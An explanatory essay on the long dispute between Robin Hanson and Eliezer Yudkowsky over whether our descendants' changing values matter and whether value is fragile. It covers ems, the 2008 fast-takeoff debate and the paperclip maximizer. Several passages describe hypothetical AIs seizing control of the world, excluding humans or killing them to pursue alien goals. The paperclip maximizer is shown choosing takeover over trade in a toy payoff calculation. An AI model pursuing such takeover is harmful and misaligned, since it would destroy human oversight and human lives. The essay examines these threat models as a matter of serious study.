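# Robin Hanson on the changing values of our descendants, and the dispute over whether value is fragile

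## The two writers and the ideas their dispute rests on

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed since 2008 about how much we should worry that our descendants will probably have different values from ours. Hanson counts AIs and software copies of human brains as descendants. He expects our descendants' values to differ from ours about as much as ours differ from our ancestors', and for most of his career he has found this acceptable. In his essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argues that a good future depends on a detailed inheritance of human values, and that minds without it would fill the universe with almost nothing of worth.

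Hanson came to economics late. His staff page, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, a doctorate in social science from Caltech, and a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Edge's profile, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes his main concern as "Friendly AI", and in particular the theory of agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own source code. More recently he has given up, for now, on building advanced AI carefully, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

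Hanson and Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias until 2009. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their longest exchange from the blog, and much of what follows comes from that book.

### The basic concepts

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake; an instrumental value is something she wants as a means. A commuter who wants a bus pass to visit friends across town would stop wanting it if she had a car, but she would still want to see her friends. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, raised the distinction with Hanson in May 2023, in one of several recorded conversations. This account of their exchange relies on the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind losing the underlying value of eating food she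 likes. Hanson replied that people can't confidently sort their own wants this way. For example, they can't be sure whether they want profits so that others will like them, or want others to like them for the sake of profits. If he is right, it is hard to say which changes in our descendants would be losses.

Value drift is change over time in what people, cultures or AIs want, whether or not anyone chose it. For example, a grandmother may have thought her marriage was her family's business, while her granddaughter thinks marriage is her own. Hanson gave the writer Zvi Mowshowitz a longer list: we no longer worship our ancestors' gods, we talk back to authority, and we rank romance above devotion to family. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient worship was a transaction, and that a worshipper of Apollo would give up the god without regret if shown that he no longer delivered. On that reading,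 the terminal value, such as health or a good harvest, stayed the same and only the means to it changed. Both sides can therefore cite the same history, depending on which wants they count as terminal values and which as means, and there is no agreed way to decide.

An em, short for emulation, is software that copies how a particular person's brain works. A short-staffed accounting firm could run forty copies of its best accountant in tax season, and each would remember her childhood and her first day at the firm. In 2008 Hanson thought ems would probably arrive before AI that programmers write by hand, while Yudkowsky thought the hand-written AI would probably come first. Ems matter to the dispute because they would start with fully human values and then live in conditions no human has known. Hanson's example of a future value change was that an em might be only mildly upset about dying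 if many other recent copies of it were still alive.

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. It wants nothing else, and it wants paperclips for their own sake rather than for any use, so it never has enough. It could be dangerous without malice. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave a toy calculation in which an AI can get a payoff of 10, in units of whatever it wants, by trading with us, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. It would choose to take over the universe. According to Lantz's paraphrase of the conversation with Grace, Hanson called the whole picture a cartoonish extreme because he could imagine no evolutionary setting that would favour such a creature.

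That objection depends on the last of the basic distinctions, between change that is driven by selection and change that is not. Suppose a street has twenty restaurants. Those whose menus draw customers stay open and are imitated, and the others close. After ten years the food on the street has moved toward what customers like, even though no cook planned it. Children's first names also change over time, but a family doesn't die out because it chose an unfashionable name, so fashions in names can drift in any direction. Yudkowsky described the same contrast on a larger scale. Before life began, a star that burned longer had no effect on what the next star would be like. But the first molecule that copied itself made errors, and some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves. Those became common, so the process in effect searched for good replicators.

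Hanson holds that human values have changed largely through selection, as restaurants do, because cultures whose practices work persist, grow and get copied by their neighbours. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson's most confident prediction about our descendants is that they will be adaptive to their circumstances. This is weaker assurance than it may sound, because selection favours whatever spreads, which need not be anything people alive today would call good. The prediction also assumes competition, since a culture that has no rivals and that nobody can leave may keep its values whether or not they are adaptive.

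### The 2008 debate on fast AI takeoff

In November and December 2008, the two men argued, in effect, about whether the future will have rivals in it. In the scenario they disputed, as the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, people build an AI that surpasses them in general intelligence, including at building AIs. It therefore soon builds a smarter AI, which builds a still smarter one, and this continues until, within weeks or even hours, some AI is able to take over the world. The participants called this "foom".

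Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. In his summary for the collected volume, Kaj Sotala writes that both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that someone should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

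Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would be the first improver that is itself thoroughly open to improvement. Evolution produced cats, but cats did not redesign evolution. Human beings invented writing and science, but their brains stayed the same. Below some level of ability, the AI would improve little because it couldn't find changes worth making, but above that level each gain would help it find the next. He did not insist that this rise in ability would take only a week; his argument would still hold if it took two years.

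Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a team that would build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. He went on to lead such a team, which in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without having taken over anything. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that these insights spread to other teams. He expected the same of AI, with many developers sharing standards and content and no project getting far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought the comparison bizarre because Engelbart's tools did not improve Engelbart's brain.

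Both men argued from very few past cases. Hanson took his growth estimates from three past jumps in the rate of growth, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, and remarked that over these three the winners had shared their gains more and more widely. Yudkowsky thought the better comparisons were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, after which the newcomers shared very little. With samples this small, the conclusion depends mostly on which events are chosen. Hanson's method was stronger, since economists had at least tested his categories on other problems. That is a reason for caution about Yudkowsky's forecast, but it falls well short of refuting it.

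### Why one ruler or many makes a difference to values

Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker could be an AI, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a world government with its own army would also qualify.

An AI might acquire an odd taste for some useless pattern of atoms while rewriting itself. If it is one of a thousand AIs of similar strength, the other 999 can trade with it, outcompete it or hold it to the law, and the taste remains a quirk. If it has no equals, it devotes all the matter it can reach to that taste. This is close to what Yudkowsky, in the debate with Hanson, called the default case. An AI built on shallow understanding changes itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it is clever enough to guarantee its own later changes. Its values then freeze forever, so the drift is short, and it is not shaped by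 selection.

The danger is different when there are many powers. If the odd taste happens to help its owners gather resources, it spreads through the thousand, and no one can stop it. Yudkowsky found this abhorrent. He foresaw agents spending much of what they have on defence, and a race for unclaimed resources that leaves little except the urge to grab more. He cited Hanson's own earlier papers for the race and its result. He concluded that any satisfactory future needs certain stable properties that hold everywhere, whether or not a singleton supplies them. Hanson saw more danger in trying to supply them. Yudkowsky explained that the builders of a Friendly AI should not give it their own opinions, but should have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Hanson replied that this too was a preference of the builders, and that many people would regard imposing it as an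 act of war.

The argument about values depends only partly on the argument about foom. Yudkowsky argued in a comment that it is much easier to show that no AI will outgrow the other AIs than to show that AIs taken together will not outgrow humans. Evenly matched AIs with no interest in humans might keep excellent order among themselves and exclude humans from it. Hanson answered that they would not want to threaten the institutions that keep the peace among them. That answer relies on law and trade, and Hanson would need it to hold even if his doubts about foom were entirely correct.

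### Three questions that people often run together

The dispute raises three separate questions: whether values will change, whether the change would be bad, and whether anyone could prevent it without unacceptable downsides. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, death from old age has so far been unavoidable, but most people still think it is bad. A parent may dislike a grown child's religion and still think that any effective way of preventing it would be worse.

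The exchange in which the two men came closest to the subject shows how easily the question of whether values will change is confused with the question of whether the change would be bad. In December 2008 Hanson wrote that as our heritage accumulates, "our beliefs and values should continue to change". Yudkowsky noticed that Hanson did not seem upset, and asked whether he would regard any change of values as a disaster. He also asked what good thing would come about in Hanson's future even if almost no one there wanted it for its own sake. If there was no such thing, he said, that future was empty of value, and almost any risk was worth taking to prevent it. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is and not as he would like it to be. That is a fair reply to the question of whether values will change, but Yudkowsky had asked whether the change would be bad. On that, Hanson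 offered only the example of ems who take death lightly, which did not seem to him a terrible thing.

Fifteen years later Hanson was still moving between the questions. When Grace asked him whether we should try to lower the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, he said, in Lantz's paraphrase, that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. One can agree with him that prevention isn't feasible without agreeing that we have no right to choose for our descendants, and vice versa. His example was computing. If the engineers of 1960 had fixed in advance what all later computers could be like, the result would probably have been bad. The example is a reason to oppose control by people who know too little, but it doesn't rule out that computing could have gone badly without their control too.

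Yudkowsky's side makes a similar slide, from "this would be terrible" to "we must stop it". In 2008 he thought prevention was possible but extremely hard, because it required building an AI that would keep its values through a billion rewrites of itself. The halt that he and Soares now demand would require stopping a race among companies and countries. Even someone who fully agrees with him about how bad the outcome would be would still need to estimate what would be lost by halting and whether the halt would last.

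Hanson's emphasis shifted in the 2020s, when he began to worry about a kind of value change already under way among humans. He calls it cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's shared norms that selection no longer corrects.

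## Hanson's case for accepting that descendants will have other values

Hanson's earlier, more relaxed view of value change rests on comparing what we are to our ancestors with what our descendants will be to us. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Human values changed a great deal as people went from foraging to farming, and again from farming to industry.
2. No generation controlled what later generations would value.
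3. We don't regard our own departure from our ancestors' values as a catastrophe.
4. So, to be consistent, we shouldn't regard our descendants' departure from our values as a catastrophe either.

In a more recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that descendants kept changing their norms and priorities even when their elders disapproved, and eventually became strong enough to win most conflicts with them. The elders made great sacrifices for them anyway. A farmer, for example, might pay for his son's schooling in the city even though he knows the boy will come home with opinions he can't stand. His generosity shows that he prefers a prosperous, changed son to a poor one, but not that he would turn down a way to keep the son's opinions as they were, since he has no such way.

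### How much values have changed

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, lists changes over the last ten thousand years: settled farming displaced hunting and gathering, states grew more complex, slavery became common, and social hierarchies and gender divisions became stricter. Someone used to living in a small band without kings would have hated much about a kingdom with slaves.

However, these are mostly changes in how people lived, and people can live differently without wanting different things. Garfinkel doubts that people took up farming because they had become less egalitarian or fonder of slavery. In his view, technology and economics caused most of the change, and values largely followed. Someone else in the same discussion felt that the people of 150,000 years ago, people today and even Hanson's ems don't differ much on some absolute scale. According to the seminar notes in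 Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson granted that one might say human values haven't changed at all, since we still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter. But he counts the changes in our laws and mission statements as evidence that our values have changed.

Hanson thinks that values changed a lot in the past. That makes the past a fair comparison for a large change in the future, whereas our calm about a small change would tell us little about how to react to a large one. But it also makes it harder to believe that our ancestors lost nothing they cared about, and Hanson has to deal with that difficulty.

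### Whether any generation chose the next one's values

No one decided that farming would spread or that states would form, and as Garfinkel points out, no one really chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. He admits a few exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence lasted. Parents also influence their children, but they have not had the power to settle what their great-grandchildren will want.

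Garfinkel concluded that it is unclear what people mean when they fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future, and he suggested three clearer fears. The first is that people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. He notes that the people in the film *The Matrix* may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have much less control over what happens to them. The second is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. This would be a loss only if the generation that took control chose something better than what would have happened anyway.

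Some readers thought the missed opportunity was more serious than Hanson had made it sound. They argued that humanity may never have had control but could still have had the potential to gain it, and that if AI is going to settle the future one way or another, the present may be the first and last chance to do so. If they are right, history is a poor guide to this decision because people in the past had no choice. Parents before the 1790s could not vaccinate their children against smallpox, but that was no reason to refuse the vaccine once it was available. The lack of control in the past is therefore a decent reason to predict that values will keep changing, but a weak reason to accept it.

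### Judging past change by the values it gave us

The step most open to attack is the one about our own departure from our ancestors' values. We judge that change by the values it gave us, so naturally we don't see it as a catastrophe. Suppose a people came, over thirty generations, to care only about the height of their towers, and stopped making music and eventually having friends. They would sincerely say that their ancestors shouldn't have prevented this. Almost any descendants would say the same, whatever they had become, so we can't use that answer to judge which changes were good.

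It seems better to ask what the ancestors would say. A Roman father had a legal power of life and death over his children. If he could learn everything we know and think about it for as long as he liked, he might come to agree with us about children, in which case the change corrected a mistake by his own standards. But then history would be reassuring only about changes that we too would accept after learning more, not about changes that come from competition or new technology and that we would go on rejecting.

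Hanson can't easily take comfort from the Roman father's change of mind, because he attributes past change less to reflection than to competition and to changes in technology and social conditions. If he is right, the father might hear all our arguments and still be appalled. Past change would then be a fair guide to future change, but Hanson would also be asking us to accept changes that might horrify us even after we fully understood them.

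I doubt that consistency requires us to accept our descendants' different values. A football fan can want her club to win without thinking that the other club's fans are wrong to want the opposite. Similarly, someone can judge the year 3000 by today's values, admit that a forager was entitled to judge us by his, and be glad that the forager had no power to stop us. This is a rather partisan way to care about the future, but it isn't contradictory.

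A middle course between preventing value change and allowing it freely is to delay it while we study it. In the discussion under *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, one commenter argued that it would be worth spending more than the next ten years, out of a billion, on understanding value drift before allowing much of it. The commenter acknowledged that people might never make progress and might stifle the future for good. Still, Hanson's comparison with our ancestors doesn't count against such a delay, because our ancestors had no chance to try one.

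The comparison does have force against anyone who thinks that a departure from present values is enough to make the future worthless. Such a person has to say that our own world is close to worthless by a forager's standards. Many people would hesitate to say that, because they would expect the forager to like something in it, perhaps children playing or friends eating together. If some departures preserve a good deal of value, a critic of AI has to explain why AIs' values would depart further from ours, or in a worse way.

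In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Hanson (2025) objects that their argument about AI is far too broad, because it would also count against our own changed grandchildren. In his paraphrase, they argue that one can't predict what a mind will want from the process that selected or trained it, so AIs that grow powerful will want strange things and will kill us to get them. Hanson applies the same reasoning to all future creatures that selection or training has changed, dividing them into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what "they" will want either, so by this reasoning they will kill us, whether or not they are AIs.

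Some of the people he talked to accepted this summary but answered that AI might change faster than other descendants. Hanson replied that culture should change human values pretty fast too, and that he saw no reason to care about calendar years rather than how much the creatures involved live through. Others said that human desires are much less pliable than those of AIs. Hanson saw much less difference, because culture makes humans quite pliable. That last reply isn't enough, because the people whom culture has persuaded to fast, to fight and to become monks all had human brains, and an AI needn't have one. Hanson's challenge is still a good one, because it forces his opponents to say what keeps human descendants from being a disaster.

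### What Hanson and Goertzel said in 2010

Hanson's acceptance of value change is more limited than people sometimes suppose, as his wording in 2010 shows. He was responding to an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, published on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the earlier name of Yudkowsky's MIRI. His essay answered what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction.

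Goertzel found that one support for the Scary Idea was the claim that human value is complex and fragile, so that an AI with a roughly human value system might soon diverge into something with little respect for human values. He doubted that human value was "particularly fragile". It had "evolved and morphed" over time and already took many forms, and he expected it to go on evolving together with AI. That history is evidence that human value can survive the kinds of change it has undergone so far, but it is weaker evidence about a change in which the new minds don't start out human. Goertzel thought that the best way to pass human values to an AI was to interact with it in real life, and that this process doesn't lend itself to guarantees.

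Hanson also cared what happened to people. He agreed that advanced AI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, but he wanted ordinary humans to be able to continue if they wished.

Hanson responded on his blog, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. Like Goertzel, he found it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to depart from our values, just as we have departed from those of earlier generations, but his reasons were quite different. Goertzel expected human value to survive the change fairly well. Hanson thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably lead to creatures with different values, "inducing behavior we dislike". In this sense, he saw a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely. By a fast takeoff he meant a sudden acceleration of the whole world economy, with machines doing most of the thinking, rather than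 the single runaway AI of the 2008 debate.

Hanson's stated reason for calling the change in values ok was that attempting a world government anytime soon to prevent it seemed riskier overall. This treats the change as the lesser of two bad outcomes, and the judgment could change if someone found a safer way to prevent it. But Hanson also mentions our ancestors alongside this reason, which suggests that he finds the change tolerable in itself and not only because preventing it would be worse. The first reason would hold even if the comparison with our ancestors failed. Neither reason implies that our descendants' values will be correct, or better than ours, and Hanson didn't claim that they would be.

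### Power and preferences in "On Value Drift"

Hanson gave a more abstract account in his 2018 post "On Value Drift". He wrote that what happens in any region of space and time results from the preferences of the actors who can influence it, how much power each has, and the constraints the universe imposes. Outcomes can therefore move away from what you want even if nobody changes their mind.

Here is a small example. A village owns 100 acres. The older generation wants 80 acres of woodland and 20 of fields, and the younger generation wants 20 of woodland and 80 of fields. Suppose they compromise in proportion to their power. If the old hold a share *p* of the power, the woodland covers

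80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p* acres.

At first the old hold 90% of the power, and the village keeps 74 acres of woodland. Twenty years later each generation holds half, and there are 50 acres. After another twenty years the old hold 10%, and 26 acres remain. No villager's preferences have changed. Constraints also affect the outcome. If a flood then ruins 20 acres of the village's land and the villagers divide the rest in the same proportions, they will have about 21 acres of woodland.

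The old could have tried to keep 90% of the power until they died, or to shape what the young wanted. With only 10% of the power, they would get 74 acres of woodland only if the young wanted a little over 73, so they would have to pass on their taste for trees almost completely. Holding firmly to their own convictions wouldn't help. The example assumes a smooth compromise, and real conflicts can be harsher. If the majority simply got its way, the woodland would fall from 80 acres to 20 in the year the young took over.

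In *AI is Acceleration* Hanson treats this loss of influence as the default for every generation. The old die or retire, and their descendants have usually been more capable than they were. He expects the same of AIs, and he says that preventing it would take "unprecedented powers over descendants". As a prediction this is well supported, since no generation has yet avoided losing influence. Hanson notes that the trend has continued strongly as lifespans have increased, which counters the possible objection that people can now own property for longer.

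The village example has only two generations. Over many generations, Hanson thought the history of values looked like a random walk, in which each step goes in a direction unrelated to the one before, and he saw no obvious limit to how far values could move. If each generation moves one unit in a random direction, the typical distance from the start after 100 generations is about ten units, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If values can differ in many independent ways, they are also unlikely to return to where they started.

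I find the random walk hard to square with Hanson's confidence that our descendants will be adaptive. Selection pushes values in particular directions and rules some out. For example, a culture can't drift for long into wanting no food. Garfinkel also doubts that human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, and he thinks technology has changed the world much more than random drift has over long periods. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the difference between the average society of 10,000 BC and that of the year 1000 would have been less than half as large as it was. If that is roughly right, Hanson's random walk describes the smaller part of the change.

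In "On Value Drift", Hanson also argued that people who worry about value drift have no special reason to focus on AI, though he accepted that AI might come with faster change. Human culture is flexible enough to produce a very wide range of values. Genetic engineering will widen that range, and ems might widen it further by modifying their brains directly. An AI that isn't an em could in principle have any values at all. In practice, he argued, such AIs will in the shorter run take on social roles similar to those of humans, including roles humans once held.

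The qualifier "in the shorter run" is important. A firm that uses an AI as a receptionist will want it to be polite and will replace it if it isn't. That gives the AI a reason to behave like a receptionist while people are supervising it. But we can't infer from this what AIs will want once they mostly deal with other AIs, and people who fear value drift care about the long run. Garfinkel, who discussed the post with other readers, said that he didn't agree with its main thesis. He argued that human biology creates at least strong biases towards certain values, and that AIs need not share them, so it is natural for anyone who fears very different and bad values to focus on AI. He also thought that AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. One can therefore agree with Hanson that no generation has controlled the future and still worry more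 about AI than about earlier changes.

### The values Hanson predicts for ems

Hanson's most detailed picture of changed values is in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He summarised its scenario on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. Once ems are cheap, they can do almost any job a human can, and factories can produce them as fast as customers want them. Their number explodes, and wages fall to near subsistence, roughly the cost of running an em. Hanson estimates that the economy would double about every month, compared with every fifteen years or so now. A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so it would live through about a century in that month. After that, its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger workers, and it would retire.

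The selection happens when employers decide whom to copy. Perhaps ten billion humans would be available for scanning, but most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive. Suppose it costs an em $10 a day to run and competition has driven wages down to $1 an hour. An em willing to work twelve hours a day covers its costs and has $2 left, while one that insists on an eight-hour day falls $2 short. After a while there would be very few ems like the second, so nobody would have to persuade them to love work. Ems would work most of the time, and Hanson expects that they wouldn't much mind.

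Attitudes to copying change in the same way. A brilliant lawyer who hates the idea of being copied will provide at most one worker, while a slightly less brilliant lawyer who is happy to be copied could provide a million. In the book, ems often copy themselves for a short task, then end or retire the copy when the task is done. Hanson expects ems who accept copying to see this as closer to forgetting an afternoon than to dying. This develops the example he gave Yudkowsky in 2008.

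Hanson bases his predictions about religion and family on a broader theory about the eras. Farming communities needed people to accept hard work, rank and strict rules, which religion and social pressure helped to enforce. Industry made people rich enough to relax and return to some forager attitudes. Most ems would be poor and face strong competition, so Hanson expects their values to move back towards those of farmers, with more religion and more respect for duty. Families would matter less for producing workers, since copying an em is much quicker than raising a child. Much of the loyalty that people now give to relatives would go to an em's clan, meaning all the copies of the same original person.

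The prediction about work is the strongest, because it follows almost directly from low wages and a free choice of whom to copy. The prediction about religion is weaker. Ems would be poor, as devout farmers were, but an em could be poor and hard-working without being religious, and employers would have no obvious reason to object. The scenario also depends on ems being the best workers for a substantial share of jobs. Hanson told Rutt that fifty years would be an ambitious estimate for reaching human-level AI by other routes, but AI developed by those routes has since advanced much faster than he expected. The book is now more useful as an example of how he reasons about values than as a forecast.

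*The Age of Em* is a milder example of changed values than it first appears. Garfinkel is surely right that it describes a future with many features most people today wouldn't endorse. But ems start out with human values, and most of the change comes from a shift in how common each kind of person is. Workaholics who don't mind being copied, for instance, already exist. So someone could accept everything in *The Age of Em* without accepting descendants whose values no human has ever held.

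## Yudkowsky's case that value is fragile

Hanson's ems start out with human values. In *Value is Fragile*, published on Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if the minds in charge of the future had never had those values, or had lost part of them. He thinks the goals that shape the future need a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals".

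Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their own morals. Suppose a teacher grew up thinking that left-handed pupils must write with their right hand, and dropped the idea when he saw that forcing them to only made them miserable. One of his morals changed, but the standard that led him to change it stayed the same.

Yudkowsky doesn't name Hanson in the essay. He argues with an imagined cosmopolitan, who says that a galaxy full of agents unlike us could find great value in their own goals, and that this would be fine. He also leaves out most of the argument, because he thinks it depends on about three quarters of everything he had written for the blog. With the help of his other writings, one can reconstruct it like this:

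1. Human value has many parts, and no simple principle generates them all.
2. The parts came from a particular evolutionary history.
3. A mind with a different history has no reason to share them, however intelligent it is.
4. For some of the parts, losing that one part alone would remove nearly all the worth of the future.
5. Valuable things come about because minds that value them act to produce them.
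6. So if the minds that shape the future don't inherit human values in detail, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

### How humans came to want so many things

Natural selection favors a gene only if it leaves more copies than its rivals. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why it didn't produce creatures that want only to pass on their genes. Such creatures would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became too ill to be worth feeding, and would then kill herself.

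Yudkowsky answers that it is hard to build a mind that can reason so well about consequences. Evolution instead produced animals that like sweet food, sex and the company of their children, all of which used to lead to more descendants. People now want these things for their own sake. A couple who use contraception still enjoy sex, even though they don't expect it to produce children.

Yudkowsky had already given a rough formula for this in a paper on what a friendly AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines everything a person values as a sum,

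U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a possible future and each term measures how well that future satisfies one human drive. The number 245 is only an illustration. Suppose programmers write ten commandments for an AI and manage to give it rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI will then ignore the other 235. If liberty is one of those, for example, the AI will take away people's liberty whenever that makes them slightly safer. Yudkowsky adds that human psychology doesn't really run on a utility function, so even this picture is too tidy.

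The formula supports the claim that value is complicated better than the claim that it is fragile. If a future scores zero on one of 245 terms and does well on the rest, the sum hardly changes. One loss can ruin everything only if some parts of value work more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the product zero. Later writers have formalized the fragility claim, but in 2009 Yudkowsky argued for it with examples.

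### Whether intelligence would lead other minds to our values

A mind needs some standard to find its goal pointless. A paperclip maximizer will judge the option of giving up paperclips by whether it would lead to more paperclips, and will find that it wouldn't. This argument responds to the common objection that a superintelligence would surely notice that making paperclips forever is pointless.

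Yudkowsky makes the same point about human arguments for human values in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue from July 2008. One speaker argues that beauty matters because it leads us to create new things instead of repeating old ones. The other replies that this merely appeals to a slightly different human value and wouldn't persuade a mind that started with no values.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence alone to produce kindness, but it doesn't establish which values a particular process will produce. An AI with no reason of its own to care about people could still care about them because of how its makers trained it.

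Yudkowsky and Soares point to natural selection to show how unpredictable such training is. In Hanson's paraphrase, nobody could have foreseen from natural selection that people would like ice cream or that peacocks would grow giant tails. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, thought the liking for ice cream was quite predictable, because a creature with limited brainpower will detect useful things by a few rough signs and so will also be drawn to new things with the same signs. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains sweets better than it explains poetry, chess or monks.

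Both seem to be right about their own examples. If so, one can predict that a trained mind will want some things its trainers didn't intend, but not which things. That makes an AI unlikely to get every human value by accident, but it leaves open how many it will get and whether the missing ones are essential.

### Three futures with one part missing

To show that a single loss can be enough, Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one thing.

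The first mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

The second wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they have real causes. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, although the discovery, lover and friend don't exist. It even feels that each moment is new when nothing new is happening.

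The third cares about everything humans care about except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Most people would agree that something has gone badly wrong in all three futures, but it is less clear that all three are worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would say the mind with the false lover is doing very well, and might count a blissful hour repeated a billion times as a billion blissful hours. One commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier essay about boredom saw no reason not to become "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our obligations to others. The universe without experience is the most convincing example, because even someone who cares only about pleasure would find no value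 in it.

The examples therefore rely on values that many but not all readers share. They also don't show that every detail matters, and Yudkowsky says that only some losses would be fatal. In *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days earlier, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". An alien could have all three but no sense of humour. If we could be friends with it, its future would presumably be worth a good deal, and the inheritance needn't be as detailed as his thesis suggests.

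He might reply that each item on the list is itself full of detail. For example, people don't get bored with breathing, but they would get bored with playing one level of a video game forever, even if the pixels were a slightly different shade each time. An alien who counted each new shade as a new game would never be bored, but to us its whole civilisation would seem to be doing the same thing over and over. So a mind could have something we could rightly call boredom and still lack what we value in it.

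### Boredom as a problem of exploring and exploiting

Boredom is a good test of whether other minds would come to share our values, because it looks useful for any intelligent agent. Yudkowsky accepts that such an agent must sometimes stop doing what it knows and try something new, but he thinks it would do this much less often than we would like.

*Exploration, Exploitation and Rationality* (2007) uses the standard model, the K-armed bandit, to describe agents who don't know how likely each reward is. In this model, a gambler faces several slot machines and doesn't know how often each one pays. She may miss a better machine if she keeps playing the best one she has found, but trying the others wastes coins on bad machines.

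Suppose there are 10 machines and she has a million coins. She tries each machine 20 times, which takes 200 coins, or 0.02% of the total. Then she plays the machine that did best for the remaining 999,800 rounds.

Twenty tries are rather few. If the best machine pays 70% of the time and the next best 60%, then after 20 tries of each she will prefer the worse of the two about one time in four, and she will then win roughly 100,000 fewer prizes. She would be wiser to try each machine 1,000 times, which takes 10,000 coins and makes that mistake very unlikely. But she would still spend 99% of her coins on a single machine.

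Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer to begin by putting a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the improvements became smaller, it would shift effort from thinking to production, repeating the best method it knew. It would never get bored, because it wanted discoveries only for the sake of paperclips.

Someone who has eaten at every restaurant in town and knows which is best will still want to go somewhere else sometimes, even though she has nothing left to learn about the restaurants. Evolution may have given us this restlessness because it helped our ancestors find food and mates, but now we want novelty for its own sake.

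The example shows that curiosity can fade once it is no longer useful if an agent has it only as a means to something else. An agent can explore well without our kind of boredom, so we can't assume that every successful mind will have it.

But the example depends on the machines staying the same. Suppose the casino secretly changes the odds every 10,000 rounds. If the gambler tests each machine 20 times after every change, she spends 20,000 of her million coins on exploring, or 2%. If the odds change every 1,000 rounds, she spends 20%. If the world kept changing this quickly, exploration would never fade. It would also last much longer with billions of options instead of ten, as there may be with possible technologies.

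Competition has a similar effect, because each agent's best choice depends on what its rivals have just invented. One commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that a single ruler who relentlessly pursued a badly chosen goal would probably make the universe dull, but expected something much more complicated from many competing agents. This is close to Hanson's view that selection keeps descendants adaptive, and it gives him a decent reason to expect them to keep inventing things.

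It is a weaker reason to expect the sort of novelty we care about. An arms race, for example, might produce a new missile every week but no new songs. An agent that explores only to win will explore only where that helps it win, even in a changing world.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had misdescribed human beings. In a comment under *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked whether the post described "the Eliezer concept of boring" rather than the human one. Plenty of people, he wrote, seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year. He suggested that when they want a new car every year, it is because novelty is a sign of status, not because they hope to learn something.

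Another commenter replied that such people's lives vary more than they appear to from outside, and that these people would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable. That seems right about extreme repetition, but Hanson's comment is still a good reason not to treat an intellectual's taste for new ideas as the human standard. People differ in how much novelty they want, so anyone who hopes to pass on human values in detail has to decide whose values to use.

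### Why Yudkowsky welcomes a strange future

Yudkowsky has no objection to descendants who look nothing like us, enjoy things we can't imagine and live lives we could never understand. In *Value is Fragile* he says the future will look like this if things go right. He expects a future that inherits nothing from human values to be dull.

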